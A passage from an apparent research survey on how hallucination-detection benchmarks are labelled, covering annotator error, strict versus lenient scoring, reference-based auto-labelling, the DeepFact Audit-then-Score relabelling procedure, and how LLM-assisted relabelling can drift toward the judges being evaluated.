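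HaluEval has the clearest difference, but its labels don't come from annotators. It counts news summaries as consistent and the false versions ChatGPT was told to write as inconsistent. For many AggreFact labels, annotators judged single words, sentences or claims, and a rule later combined those judgments into one label, so the labels can't show how people form an overall impression. In the second AggreFact set, 54% of the sentences in the manual check were fragments or otherwise unclear. The judges' accuracy is also uncertain. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the comparison works only if a judge is wrong about at most 17.5% of sentences. All five measured error rates were below that limit, but their confidence intervals all extended above it.

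Missed errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose an annotator follows the strict rule but misses each error 40% of the time. A summary with one error would pass 40% of the time, and one with three errors only 6%. The labels would then depend on the number of errors, as an average does, even though the annotator never meant to excuse any of them.

Either explanation is a problem for metrics that fail a text over one error. If an annotator accepts a ten-sentence summary with one false sentence, a strict metric that correctly rejects the summary is marked wrong, while a lenient one that scores it 0.9 and passes it is marked correct. Poor agreement with overall labels is therefore not a good reason to give up strict scoring. It would be better to have people label each sentence or fact and have a program apply the pass-or-fail rule, as in TRIVIA+.

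Sentence labels can miss errors too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 10,000 human-labelled sentences, each split into about five atomic facts. The average verdict matched the labels better than the lowest verdict did, for all five judges on both datasets. But when they checked 20 sentences that had a positive label and a fact that all five judges rejected, only nine contained a real error. Because the judges raised so many false alarms, the average's better match is weak evidence about how the annotators judged the sentences.

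### Labels made for another purpose

A label can be right under one definition of hallucination and wrong under another. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which a model answers general questions without a source document. Researchers often label these answers automatically by comparing them with a short gold reference. If the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reference is "Shakespeare", a labeller that requires the reference to support every detail will mark the true answer "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford" as a hallucination.

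The researchers collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and compared them with the verdicts of seven LLM judges. In one prompt, they told the judges to reject anything the gold reference didn't support, and in another, to reject only contradictions and specific false claims. GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 answers the human annotator had accepted when given the first prompt, and 76 when given the second. However, it also accepted more of the 401 answers the annotator had rejected, 47 with the second prompt compared with 4 with the first. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the first prompt less strictly, since it rejected only 84 of the accepted answers with that prompt and 54 with the second.

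To confirm that the extra details were the cause, Valjakka and colleagues removed them from a set of answers and used the first prompt again. The share of good answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Programs, not people, produced these faulty labels. The researchers don't object to the strict rule for summaries, which are often meant to be consistent with the source. But human annotators need equally clear instructions about whether true additions count as errors.

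### Labels that can change

Research reports written by AI are even harder to label, because checking one claim can require reading several papers. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from reports in their own fields. They proposed the research questions themselves and chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists labeled only 60.8% of these correctly.

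About four in five of the hidden tests were false claims, and the researchers had made most of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The result therefore mainly shows that experts overlook planted errors in long technical reports. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different.

Huang and colleagues then let the labels change through a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

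1. A verification model checks every claim in the benchmark.
2. If it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and reasons.
3. An auditor, here the human specialist, compares these reasons with the existing ones and keeps the stronger case.
4. The researchers update the benchmark and score the model against the new labels.

The specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly strong models. Some of the gain may come from looking at the claims again. In the first round, the specialists switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one on 22.4% of the tests, and from a right answer to the model's wrong one on 2.8%. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer about five times out of six, so they weren't just accepting what the model proposed.

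The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work. The specialists spent about half as long on the three rounds of revising the test claims' labels as they had on the first labels.

### Drift toward the judges

All three relabelling projects used language models to find doubtful labels, and the corrected benchmarks also test language models. People recheck a label when a model disagrees with it, so they miss mistakes that the model shares with the original annotator. In the first DeepFact round, the specialist and the model were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden tests, and none of those answers improved.

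Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a judge is also wrong on 100 claims, including 40 of the mislabeled ones. The judge's true accuracy is 90%, but its measured accuracy is 88% because it disagrees with 120 labels. If people then review every disagreement and always decide correctly, they fix 60 labels. The other 40 wrong labels still match the judge's mistakes, and its measured accuracy rises to 94%.

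A second judge, also 90% accurate, might share only 4 of those 40 mistakes. Its verdicts would differ from 132 of the corrected labels, giving it a score of 86.8%. The corrections improved the labels, but they also made two equally accurate judges appear 7 points apart.

Seo and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding from their ranking the four models that had flagged labels. The ranking still included related models, such as o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. The authors who made the final decisions had also read a model's reasoning first, which may have swayed them in close cases.

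The risk is greater in DeepFact because Huang and colleagues used their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, to challenge labels in the last two rounds and then tested it on the resulting labels. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4%, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. Drift probably explains only part of this lead, since another system that had challenged labels in the first round scored 68.8%.

They also reviewed the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels of SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, and this raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it, so 94.7% is best read as an upper estimate.

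The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the reasoning style of the models involved. They plan to have experts recheck the labels whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They also tried accepting a change only if both the specialist and a second model agreed, but this made little difference (88% instead of 86% after the second round, and 90.2% instead of 90.9% after the third).

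LLM-assisted relabelling is most clearly worthwhile for plain errors, such as a wrong resolution number, because anyone can confirm the correction in the source document. It is riskier for ambiguous claims, where the source doesn't settle the answer and a persuasive argument can change the label either way. Those claims are better kept under a separate label and out of the rankings. The only way to estimate how many shared mistakes remain is for people to recheck a random sample of the labels that no model disputed, without seeing any model's verdict.
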